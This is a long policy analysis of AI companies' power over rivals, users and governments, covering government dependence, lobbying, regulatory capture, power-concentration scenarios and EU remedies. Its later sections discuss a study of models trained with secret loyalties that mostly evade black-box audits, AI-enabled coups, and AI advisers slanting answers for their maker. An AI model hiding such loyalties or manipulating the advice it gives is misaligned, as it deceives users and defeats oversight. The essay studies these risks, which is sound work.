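A clear example of the chokepoint effect involves the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court and had been in touch with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. The two sides' accounts leave it unclear whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him. Either way, he lost an American company's service because of US sanctions, and the court later chose German open-source software to replace Microsoft's.

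Other governments have since had to consider whether the same could happen to them. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarises a think-tank article by Emanuele Rossi, who says the question for America's allies is how predictable their access to US models will be. Washington has a reason to avoid cutoffs, since each one encourages foreign customers to look for other suppliers. In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court to fight any order to suspend its services in Europe.

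Agreements that give citizens an AI assistant extend this dependence from officials to the public. In May 2026 Malta and OpenAI announced that citizens who completed a course on AI could get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Estonia had already arranged for secondary-school pupils to use a version of ChatGPT made for education. Nobody is committed to continuing after a free year, but if much of a small country relies on the same assistant by then, its government will find it harder to refuse the renewal price or ban the product.

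### Who received the most capable cyber models

In 2026, AI companies began deciding which organisations could defend themselves with the newest tools. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but kept it off general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to a small group of named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In September OpenAI similarly restricted its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

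Anthropic's choice made sense as a way to protect the most people quickly. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, the fix reaches customers everywhere, including those who never use the model. That reason applies less to a bank, which mainly protects itself and gains a head start over other banks. Anthropic's named partners were also all American. A hospital group in Portugal would have had to wait for its software suppliers to find and fix the flaws.

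Governments had uneven access too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, examined Astra before its release. The European Commission arranged separately with OpenAI to use a frontier model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. An opinion piece in The Jakarta Post calls the deal baffling. It argues that the Commission is showing an American defence contractor where Europe's hospitals, power grids and transport are vulnerable, and that US authorities could obtain this information under the CLOUD Act.

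How serious this is depends on who runs the model and whether OpenAI keeps the results. If the Commission can run the searches on machines it controls and delete the records, an American court could demand little. Doing without the model is also risky, because attackers will eventually have something similar. A less obvious problem is that the Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against OpenAI, so part of its security now depends on a company it may have to fine.

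The US government also influenced some of these choices. According to Rossi, it had earlier restricted the sharing of AI technology with other countries. A foreign ministry seeking a place on such a list may therefore need the goodwill of both the company and the US government.

### When dependence changed an official decision

The best evidence that dependence on a company can lead a government to bend its rules comes from cloud computing. In April 2020, FedRAMP began reviewing Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. The Justice Department was already using it, as the rules allowed. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. ProPublica reports that the reviewers spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions without getting what they needed, and that FedRAMP ended the review in October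 2023.

Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department's chief information officer supported the company. FedRAMP restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect the agencies already using it.

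Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions attached to the approval. FedRAMP also faced other pressures, since it was short of staff and the Justice Department considered the new service an improvement on its old data centres. But the reviewers cited existing use as a reason to approve a product they could not vouch for. AI suppliers can win approval the same way, because federal agencies may buy an AI service while its FedRAMP review is still under way. FedRAMP has since shrunk to about two dozen employees.

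The Pentagon, by contrast, reacted to its dependence on Anthropic by turning against the company. The difference may be due to public attention as well as the available alternatives. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies are most likely to get their way on technical issues that voters ignore. Encryption diagrams get very little public attention, whereas autonomous weapons were front-page news.

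### Rules written into contracts

A supplier has a formal say in rules set by contract, because it has to sign the contract. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that the United States now governs military AI largely through "regulation by contract". A US agency normally has to publish a draft of a regulation and consider public comments, but it can negotiate a contract in private, as the Pentagon did with OpenAI.

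Goodwin and Salem fear that decisions about how to configure and use an AI system will replace much open rule-making. Two courts reviewed Hegseth's decision to exclude Anthropic, so Goodwin and Salem go too far when they complain that the present arrangement leaves these matters to the "unreviewable discretion" of a cabinet secretary and company executives. But the courts could decide only whether the exclusion was lawful, not what the surveillance policy should be. Goodwin and Salem want Congress to settle such questions, for instance by barring contractors from supplying AI for mass surveillance.

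A company can also gain influence from technical control that the contract barely mentions. In a separate article, Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control over the cloud where its models run may limit the Pentagon more than Anthropic's written restrictions would have. She thinks the larger failure is that the government did not secure enough transparency and audit rights.

### Other ways to influence the rules

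AI companies can try to influence the rules through **lobbying and election spending** even when a government doesn't depend on them. The number of firms lobbying on AI in the United States nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules over state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

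These interests were at stake in the New York congressional primary that Gautam Mukunda compared with the East India Company's influence in Parliament. Companies and their executives backed different candidates, and the winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda thinks the spending may have worked anyway, because every American politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. That is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too frightened to introduce. Casinos and oil companies could frighten legislators in the same way, so this kind of influence does not require a government to depend on AI.

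**Expertise** matters more when officials cannot check what a company tells them. In Rossi's example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the leading American ones, while DeepSeek's own tests put it close to American models released about two months earlier. The two used different tests, so neither figure is simply wrong, but a government without its own evaluators would have had only the company's estimate. A state can reduce this dependence by hiring a few hundred specialists, though they still need the companies' permission to test models before release.

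**Company policies can become the model for a law.** Starting in 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they would test for and what safeguards they would then add. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework. This gave legislators a rule they knew companies could carry out, but it left most decisions about what risk is acceptable to the companies. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons, but does not need the state's approval.

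A company uses a government's dependence most directly when it threatens to withhold service. Singh and Reuel suggest that AI companies could deter regulation by threatening to relocate. They cite Singapore, where technology contributed 17.7% of economic output in 2024, but that figure covers the whole sector, not just a few AI developers.

Companies' threats to withdraw services over regulation have had mixed results. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. That spring, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month after the country's privacy regulator acted against it, and changed its privacy notices and controls in order to return. Meta carried out its threat in Canada, where it has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram since August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under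 a new law. Canada kept the law, but the publishers lost readers and got no money from Meta. Losing a model that government offices needed to process claims would presumably put more pressure on a government than losing news links did.

### Users as political allies

Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen describe a different source of strength in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), which they call the tacit allegiance of consumers. Politicians hesitate to regulate a platform that people use every day because they expect its users to be angry. The company may not need to lobby or threaten anyone, and its strength grows with the number of people whose routines depend on it.

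Uber made this support visible in 2015. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit the growth of ride-hailing services, the company added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed long waits or no cars. The city dropped the plan. Three years later, after several taxi drivers had killed themselves and traffic had worsened, the city adopted a cap. Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance to weaken in roughly this way, when people begin to judge a platform as citizens and not just as customers.

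TikTok had a worse result in March 2024, when it urged American users to call Congress about a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Calls flooded congressional offices, and a House committee approved the bill 50–0. Some members said the calls had confirmed their fears about the app's influence. The bill became law, but Trump, who had a large TikTok following by the time he took office, repeatedly delayed enforcing it.

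ChatGPT has far more users than Uber had in 2015, and many use it for work or study. An AI company could also shape how its assistant explains a proposed law, which would be harder to notice than a button in an app. But users can often move to a rival assistant, so a rule that burdens only one company may not anger them much. A law that made every assistant worse would be a better test of Culpepper and Thelen's account.

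### What companies wanted and what governments adopted

| Measure | What companies wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic came to think its benefits probably outweighed its costs | The governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025) | Several large companies favoured it; Anthropic opposed it | The Senate removed it from a bill by 99 votes to 1 |
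| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI and Meta preferred national rules | It became law |
| California's SB 813 (2025) | Developers stood to gain protection from some lawsuits | The legislature did not pass it that year |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | AI investors campaigned against it | It became law after changes that brought it closer to SB 53 |
| White House accord (2026) | OpenAI called for mandatory national rules; Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown | Six companies signed voluntary commitments |

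SB 813 offered companies the clearest bargain. As introduced, it would have let California's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The bill's main backer was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, so the bill was not simply an industry request.

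A specialist certifier could update its tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But if developers can choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient. ProPublica found this problem in FedRAMP, where cloud companies pay the firms that assess them. Two of these firms privately told FedRAMP's reviewers that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft, according to a former reviewer, yet they recommended the product. One of the firms denies this. SB 813 would have made leniency more harmful, because a lenient certificate could have caused an injured person to lose her case.

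The White House accord shows how hard it can be to tell what "the industry" wanted. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". He had previously said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that the industry coordinate to slow its pace.

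The accord therefore demanded less than what two of its signatories had publicly asked for. The two companies may have asked for strict rules because they expected Trump to refuse, so asking carried little risk. But Trump also had his own reasons for light regulation, including competition with China, and didn't need pressure from a supplier to act on them. Whether the companies spend money to get Congress to pass the strict rules will be a better test of their sincerity.

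The outcome of Europe's AI Act was more mixed. *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 against classifying general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The final law largely matched that position, but it also set separate duties for makers of such models, including safety tests for the most capable ones. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Companies got much of what they wanted even though European governments did not rely heavily on any one of them.

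### Does support for a law show capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving it. An investigator should say what the public interest required, then show that the policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this change and helped cause it.

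The approval of GCC High meets much of this standard. The White House had told FedRAMP in a memo to conduct rigorous reviews, but FedRAMP approved a product it could not properly assess, after Microsoft had pressed for approval. Carpenter and Moss also require a consistent or repeated pattern, which a single approval can't establish.

SB 53 is a weaker candidate, although Anthropic, a leading AI company, supported it. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little more of it, while competitors had to take on similar work. That is a selfish reason to support the law, but it does not make the law bad for the public. The law also makes it harder for Anthropic to abandon its promises later. California imposed no such duties before SB 53, so the law probably moved policy towards the public interest, though less far than SB 1047 would have.

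Opposition is equally hard to interpret. A company may fight a rule because it would prevent harm at the company's expense, or because it is badly written. An investigator learns more by comparing the law with the strictest version that had a realistic chance of passing, then finding out who removed the stricter provisions and why. To show that dependence was the cause, the investigator would also need evidence that officials feared losing the service. FedRAMP's reviewers included such evidence in their summary, but no similar document is publicly known for any of the AI laws in the table.

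## Could control of an AI intermediary lead to a catastrophic concentration of power?

The larger worry about AI intermediaries is that someone could use one to gain power that no vote or court could take back, whereas a company that wins a lenient law may still lose the next vote or court case. Nobody has yet gained such power this way, so the argument for the danger depends on reasoning about how people gain and lose power, and evidence supports only some of its steps.

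### What would make a concentration of power catastrophic

In this section, a concentration of power is catastrophic if a small group gains power over a society and elections, courts, competitors and public resistance can no longer reverse it. If even one of these can still do so, the situation may be terrible, but people can recover.

Ordinary monopoly profit is far from a catastrophic concentration of power. If a dominant assistant company raised its price from $20 to $40 a month and 100 million subscribers paid it, the company would gain $24 billion a year. That would be a serious harm, but customers could see what they were paying, a rival could undercut the price and a court could order a remedy. A company that charged nothing could do far more harm if it chose which evidence judges and ministers saw and nobody could replace it.

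It is hard to tell whether people could still reverse a loss of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people lose both their influence over important decisions and every realistic means of restoring it. People in that position might still be numerous and well off. Portugal's dictatorship lasted more than 40 years, then fell within a day in 1974 when army officers turned against it. An observer in 1960 could not have known that it was reversible. With AI, too, observers at the time could at most see whether the means of reversal were disappearing.

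The researcher Rose Hadshar uses a stricter, global standard in *Extreme power concentration*, under which a few people make all the important decisions about the future. She notes that no company today earns even 1% of the world's income. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers an extreme case in which one country, company or person holds almost all global power. This section's definition can be met within a single society, which makes the outcome easier to reach but also easier to undo, because other countries could still apply pressure.

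### The argument in five premises

1. One AI intermediary becomes hard to replace.
2. It mediates consequential decisions by citizens, businesses and officials.
3. A few people control how it behaves.
4. Others cannot detect misuse, or cannot correct it.
5. States cannot or will not intervene.

If all five premises hold for long enough, those few people could gain power that nobody else can reverse, though someone would still have to take the opportunity.

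There is only limited evidence that one intermediary is becoming irreplaceable. The leading model changes within months, and even the Pentagon managed to replace Claude. But control of AI intermediaries could still concentrate power without a single dominant company. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, and warns that failures in these services could affect many companies at once. If all three obeyed the same government order, customers could not escape it by switching between them.

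Every version of the argument assumes that AI will mediate consequential decisions, because an assistant used only for tasks like planning menus gives its owner very little power. AI already mediates some consequential decisions, including military targeting, and experiments have shown that assistants can change what people buy and believe. But people still make most such decisions themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That could still mean many conversations across a whole population, but it falls far short of a society handing its decisions over to AI.

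The evidence is strongest for control by a few people. The Grok incidents showed that one employee can change the answers every user gets. But a chief executive still depends on staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Hadshar expects this dependence to weaken as AI companies replace their employees with AI.

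Whether outsiders could detect misuse is partly a technical question. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models of three sizes to secretly favour a particular person or group, then tested whether auditors could catch them from their outward behaviour. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model favoured, but they still usually failed. Checking the training data worked reliably, but an outside auditor can do that only if the company or a court provides the data. The experiment shows that someone could hide such a loyalty, but there is no public evidence that any company has. Detection also wouldn't prevent a catastrophic concentration of power if nobody could stop the misuse. Users noticed Grok's worst answers almost at once, and they had other assistants to turn to.

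The claim that states cannot or will not intervene has the least support. In 2026 the European Commission forced Meta to open WhatsApp, and the US government excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work. Officials did give way to a supplier they depended on when they approved Microsoft's GCC High, but that is a smaller case. Even effective intervention might not prevent the catastrophe, because a government could take over the intermediary and use it to keep itself in power.

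The premises are not independent, since a company that nobody can replace is also harder for a state to restrain. Their probabilities therefore can't simply be multiplied, which would give 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if each had a 50% chance. Some versions of the argument also rest on only three or four of the premises. Surveys of AI researchers are little help in estimating the probability, because they usually cover human extinction or people losing control of AI, which are different outcomes.

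### A company's leaders use the position themselves

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let someone seize a country with much less help from other people. Anyone who has done so in the past has needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to fire, while officials can leak the plan or stay at home. AI could replace much of this cooperation by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. The paper identifies three things that would raise the risk: AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

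Hadshar's later article illustrates an intermediary's power with a fictional company, Apex AI, which in the 2030s supplies the systems that advise a powerful US government council. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster. Citizens consult their own AI advisers, most of which run on one of the two companies' models, and get answers defending the merger. The president's proposal quietly fails. Officials and citizens both think they have checked the case for the merger, but their answers come from the companies that want to merge.

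The example makes the large assumptions that AI capable of AI research improves itself very quickly, which puts Apex ahead, and that the government lets the company's systems both produce and evaluate the policy advice it receives. Influencing advice also gives a company far less power than commanding an army would. Hadshar acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that a group that seized one institution would still be far from making every important decision.

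A company might instead become so rich that existing institutions no longer mattered. Suppose its income starts at 1% of the world's total and grows by 50% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 99, so the company passes half of the total when

(1.50 ÷ 1.03)ⁿ = 99, which gives n ≈ 12 years.

Reaching 99% would take about 24 years. Throughout, the company would need electricity, chips and customers from the people it was overtaking, and every government would have to refrain from taxing it heavily or breaking it up. Hadshar says many complications make this outcome less likely, and twelve years is a long time for every government to stay passive.

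The leaders of a plot that relied on AI could also lose control of the plot. One reply to *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, points out that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI's goals differed from theirs, it might end up in control of the country instead of them. This risk would give a cautious executive a reason not to try, but it is less likely to deter the people who attempt coups, because they are not usually cautious.

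### A government takes control of the intermediary

A government already has police, courts and an army, so it is closer than a company to a catastrophic concentration of power. It might nationalise an AI supplier or just threaten it, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did when he raised the Defense Production Act with Anthropic. It could then demand records of what citizens ask the model, or have the model refuse to help opposition groups. China's rules for AI services already control much of what assistants say about politics.

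*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes corporate and state concentration of power as different patterns with similar outcomes, since ordinary people lose control in both. Its claim that the concentration of AI infrastructure will be nearly impossible to reverse goes well beyond the evidence.

The state and the company may also help each other. Singh and Reuel point out that AI companies can increase a state's power through surveillance and propaganda, while the state can offer them subsidies and protection from antitrust cases. A deal like this would be especially dangerous because the company would stop resisting the government and the government would stop restraining the company.

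Hadshar describes several ways AI could make a military coup easier. In one, officials arrange for military AI to be trained to obey a head of state instead of the law. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. AI systems trained to obey one leader would carry out such an order.

This seems more plausible in the near term than a company overthrowing a state, particularly where courts are weak. But Judge Rita Lin's ruling against the Trump administration showed that an American court could still stop part of a campaign against an AI company.

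### Institutions lose influence with nobody planning it

A catastrophe may happen without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the US, for example, about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

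Citizens would lose bargaining power if the state came to rely less on taxing their work. Suppose a state gets $80 of every $100 in tax from people's work, and a general strike halves that. The strike costs the state $40. If taxes on AI companies' profits later supply $90 of every $100, the same strike costs it $5. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention.

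Politicians might ask an AI intermediary which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. They would keep their formal authority, but their decisions would increasingly depend on analysis they couldn't check. Competition also encourages dependence on AI. A ministry that insists on human review may be slower than one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind a rival.

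Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution may fail to correct another. If automation leaves people without wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate problem, but people would then depend on a state that no longer relies on them for tax revenue.

*Who's in Charge?* suggests that people would compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with AI alone. If these teams win customers by working faster, even though their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still appear to be doing it.

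Davidson replies in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the economic argument is unconvincing as stated, because people without wages could still own shares and have AI invest for them. He takes more seriously a version in which AI systems don't seek power but are partly misaligned (their goals differ somewhat from what people want), though he finds it only possibly plausible. His point about ownership is a good one for people with savings, but those without any would need support from the state. Even shareholders would depend on the state to enforce their property rights, and without wages they may have no other income if they lose their investments.

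Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas in his view real people organise when a technology threatens them. New York's eventual cap on ride-hailing and the protests by Microsoft's employees fit his account. But he also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict, and a government might use such a conflict to justify taking emergency powers.

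Gradual disempowerment also does not fully fit the definition of catastrophe used here, because it might leave no group of people in charge. A reader replying to *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong thinks it more likely that power would end up with some humans, or with AI systems that are misaligned in a more straightforward way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Hadshar describes a version in which elections continue and people vote for whoever offers the best handouts, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Nobody would need to have planned this at the start, because the people who happened to control the AI systems would gain power as everyone else lost it.

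### Do rivals, states, users or past experience make this unlikely?

**Rivals** are the best protection against a takeover by one company's leaders, as long as those rivals stay close behind. An executive who slanted the company's model would risk losing customers to a competitor that exposed the change. Hadshar replies that automated AI research could turn a short lead into a lasting one, because the leader's better models would speed up its work on the next ones. Epoch AI's index showed no runaway lead up to June 2026. But rivalry gives little protection against a government that controls all the companies, or against gradual disempowerment, which competition helps to cause.

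States have strong physical means of controlling AI companies. Singh and Reuel note that a government can cut a company off from the electricity grid or restrict its access to chips. Data centres are large, and a company can't move them abroad to escape a regulator. It would therefore find it very hard to openly defy a capable government. It could achieve more by making itself useful to officials, so that they never want to act against it. Singh and Reuel cite a 2023 paper which argues that technology companies are unlikely to replace states but may be able to capture or ignore them. State power is a much weaker safeguard for a small country whose AI runs in foreign data centres, and it offers no protection if the government itself is the danger.

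Users can leave an assistant they distrust, which limits how badly a company can treat its customers. But the option to leave doesn't help people when others use AI on them. A benefits claimant can't cancel the housing office's subscription, and a protester can't opt out of police surveillance. A customer who switches assistants still lives under a government whose ministers rely on the old one. Leaving works best early, when many people can leave together and the company still needs their money.

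Past experience is more encouraging than the long delays suggest. Courts and regulators took decades to open up the Bell System, but they succeeded, and a slow remedy is good enough if the company cannot become too powerful to regulate in the meantime. But none of those monopolies commanded an army, advised the judges or could do without its workforce. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, quotes her as doubting that checks that evolved to work at human speed will still work at AI speed. The East India Company is a worse precedent, since it governed millions of people for about a century. The British state eventually took away the company's power, but then ruled Indians itself.

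### Should a company be able to refuse a government?

Suppose a president orders the army's AI systems to help detain opposition politicians on the eve of an election. If the supplier has trained its model to refuse, the refusal might save the election. Now suppose a court orders the police to arrest the supplier's chief executive for fraud, and the police's AI systems refuse to help. In both cases the supplier uses its ability to train models to refuse orders, and nothing in the technology restricts that ability to good causes.

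Soldiers, like AI companies, are unelected, and societies have often been glad when soldiers refused an order. But each soldier decides separately, so a refusal succeeds only if many people think the order is wrong. If an army relies on one company's model, a few people decide in advance which orders the model will refuse, and their decision applies everywhere at once. Taking that decision away from the company doesn't restore the soldiers' check, because it gives the president a force that never refuses.

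Anthropic's open refusal of the Pentagon's terms was fairly safe but also weak, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A refusal that no government could get around would better protect people from a tyrant, but it would also give the company a veto over a legitimate government.

### One supplier, several suppliers or state control

How serious this conflict becomes depends on who supplies the AI. The table compares three simple arrangements. Real countries mix them.

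| Arrangement | Misuse of power | Accountability | Safety from accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One private supplier | Its leaders could affect everyone who depends on it | Regulators know whom to question but may fear losing the service | It has no rival to race against, but one flaw reaches everyone |
| Several private suppliers | No one company controls everything, but someone planning abuse can look for the least strict supplier | Customers and regulators can compare them, but have more companies to watch | Competition may lead to rushed releases, but a flaw in one model may not affect the others |
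| State control | The government adds control of AI to its police and army | Voters and courts can restrain it where they still have power, though secrecy makes this harder | It can delay a dangerous release, but may hide faults or race against other states |

Having several suppliers seems the best protection against the catastrophe defined here, provided they really are independent. For countries without a leading AI company of their own, it also matters whether the suppliers answer to different governments.

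The case for fewer suppliers is strongest if the main danger is a disastrous accident. A single careful developer could spend an extra year testing a model without losing customers, while a company with four close rivals might feel it can't wait a month. People who mainly fear an accident may therefore favour one developer under strict public control, which would alarm those who mainly fear tyranny.

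## What could limit the power of an AI intermediary?

An AI intermediary has power over rivals because it controls their access to users, over users because they find it hard to leave it or check what it does, and over governments because they struggle to replace it. A remedy for one kind of power may do nothing about the others. For example, an EU requirement that Google open Android phones to rival assistants would not help a ministry whose only AI supplier has withdrawn. Some remedies also make AI easier to misuse, which is the main reason not to adopt all of them.

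### Rules on how a platform treats its rivals

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes applying to AI the kind of rules that American law has long applied to railways, telephone networks and other industries prone to monopoly. Three of these rules would reduce a platform's power over its rivals.

An interoperability rule requires a platform to let outside services connect to it. After the Carterfone case, technical standards of this kind brought many new makers of telephone equipment into the market. The platform has to build and secure the connections itself. When such a rule fails, it is usually because the platform stalls by offering connections that technically work but are slow or incomplete.

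A non-discrimination rule makes a platform offer outsiders the same terms as its own services. Regulators can easily order this, but platforms can easily get around it. If the owner of a messaging app charges every AI assistant €0.05 a message, including its own, rivals pay a real fee while the owner only moves money between its own accounts. The European Commission avoided this problem by ordering free access to WhatsApp, but a company that must serve its rivals for free has less reason to improve the service.

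Structural separation goes further by forbidding a company to own both a platform and the services that compete on it, so the platform has no service of its own to favour. In 1906 the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that a railway with its own coal mines could not put other mines at a disadvantage. Three years later the Supreme Court badly weakened the rule by letting railways own shares in the coal companies whose coal they carried. In AI, separating cloud companies from model developers would also cut off investment that pays for much of the developers' computing.

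Narechania and Sitaraman want rules set in advance because antitrust courts act after the harm, one case at a time. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that antitrust cases can take a decade to produce remedies. Narechania and Sitaraman answer the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate by arguing that the industry's layers stay much the same while its products change, and that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves. This is convincing for chips and cloud computing but less so for models, where the leading company changes so often that a rule aimed at it could soon apply to the wrong one.

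### The EU's orders to Google

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules of this kind for gatekeepers. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission told Google in detail how to carry out two existing duties under the Act: sharing search data with other search engines and opening Android to rival services. The instructions are binding, although the procedure itself carries no fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

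Google had already offered some search data, but with 90% to 100% of the unique queries removed. It had also excluded AI chatbots, and there was no meaningful uptake. Under the new terms, set out in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), a chatbot that searches the web can qualify if it meets these conditions:

- It has offered search in the EU for at least two consecutive years, or its company is less than two years old and has raised more than €50 million.
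- Its search service has averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year.
- Its company is not under EU sanctions, and no country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data-protection risk controls it.
- It processes the data in the European Economic Area or gives it equivalent protection elsewhere.
- An independent auditor approves its safeguards before it receives any data, again within six months, and then every year.

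The first condition seems to leave a gap. A five-year-old company that added web search to its chatbot last year hasn't offered search for long enough to qualify by one route, and the company itself is too old to qualify by the other.

A qualifying company can receive data for up to five years on what people searched for, which results they saw and what they clicked. Google must first remove account details and exact times, drop queries that contain rare terms such as full names, and ensure that each user shares a location, device type and language with at least about 1,000 others. The recipient may use the data only to improve its search, for instance by learning which web pages best answer a question about housing benefit, and not to train a general-purpose model. Google can charge the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, and in some cases more if the recipient is also very large.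 The price is due to be set by January 2027, so nobody yet knows how much the data will help.

The second decision concerns Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have. The companion page on AI services in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) lists 11 features that Google must open free of charge. They include waking an assistant by voice, reading what is on the screen and carrying out tasks inside other apps. Google has kept many of them almost entirely for Gemini. It must open the features by August 2027, but has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

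Google may restrict five of the features to assistants that meet certain privacy and security standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that these are almost exactly the features a rival most needs, because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act for her. Google defines the detailed conditions, approves the outside certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper judge which outsiders to trust.

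Under Zhang and Xu's certification scheme, a platform that writes the standards can regain its veto. The Commission has tried to prevent this by banning commercial conditions, requiring Google to consult on the draft terms and entitling each applicant to a decision within four weeks. But a condition such as being "adequately hardened" against attack still leaves Google a lot of discretion.

Google appealed both decisions on 28 September, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* (2026) reports Google's claim that the Commission is forcing it to share private searches without enough anonymisation and to weaken Android's security. DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, called the anonymisation sound, though it competes with Google and could benefit from the data.

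As of early September 2026, no AI assistant was a gatekeeper in its own right under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). Google is a gatekeeper because of Android, Search and several other services, but not because of Gemini. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the DMA does not list generative AI among the services it covers. It does cover search engines, so they think ChatGPT could become a gatekeeper through its search function if OpenAI meets the thresholds. Until then, the DMA's ban on self-preferencing does not apply to what ChatGPT recommends.

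### Helping users leave, and making assistants loyal

Portable memory would let a user take an assistant's stored notes to a rival. In the earlier invented example, teaching a new assistant cost the user $100, so her supplier could be up to $8.33 a month worse than a rival before she left. If an export file cut that cost to $20, that gap would fall to $20 ÷ 12 ≈ $1.67 a month.

Kapoor and colleagues want governments to explore applying existing data-portability rules to AI agents from the start. EU privacy law already entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, but regulators do not count the company's inferences as provided data. A user could therefore take her messages mentioning a nut allergy, but perhaps not the assistant's conclusion that she worries about money.

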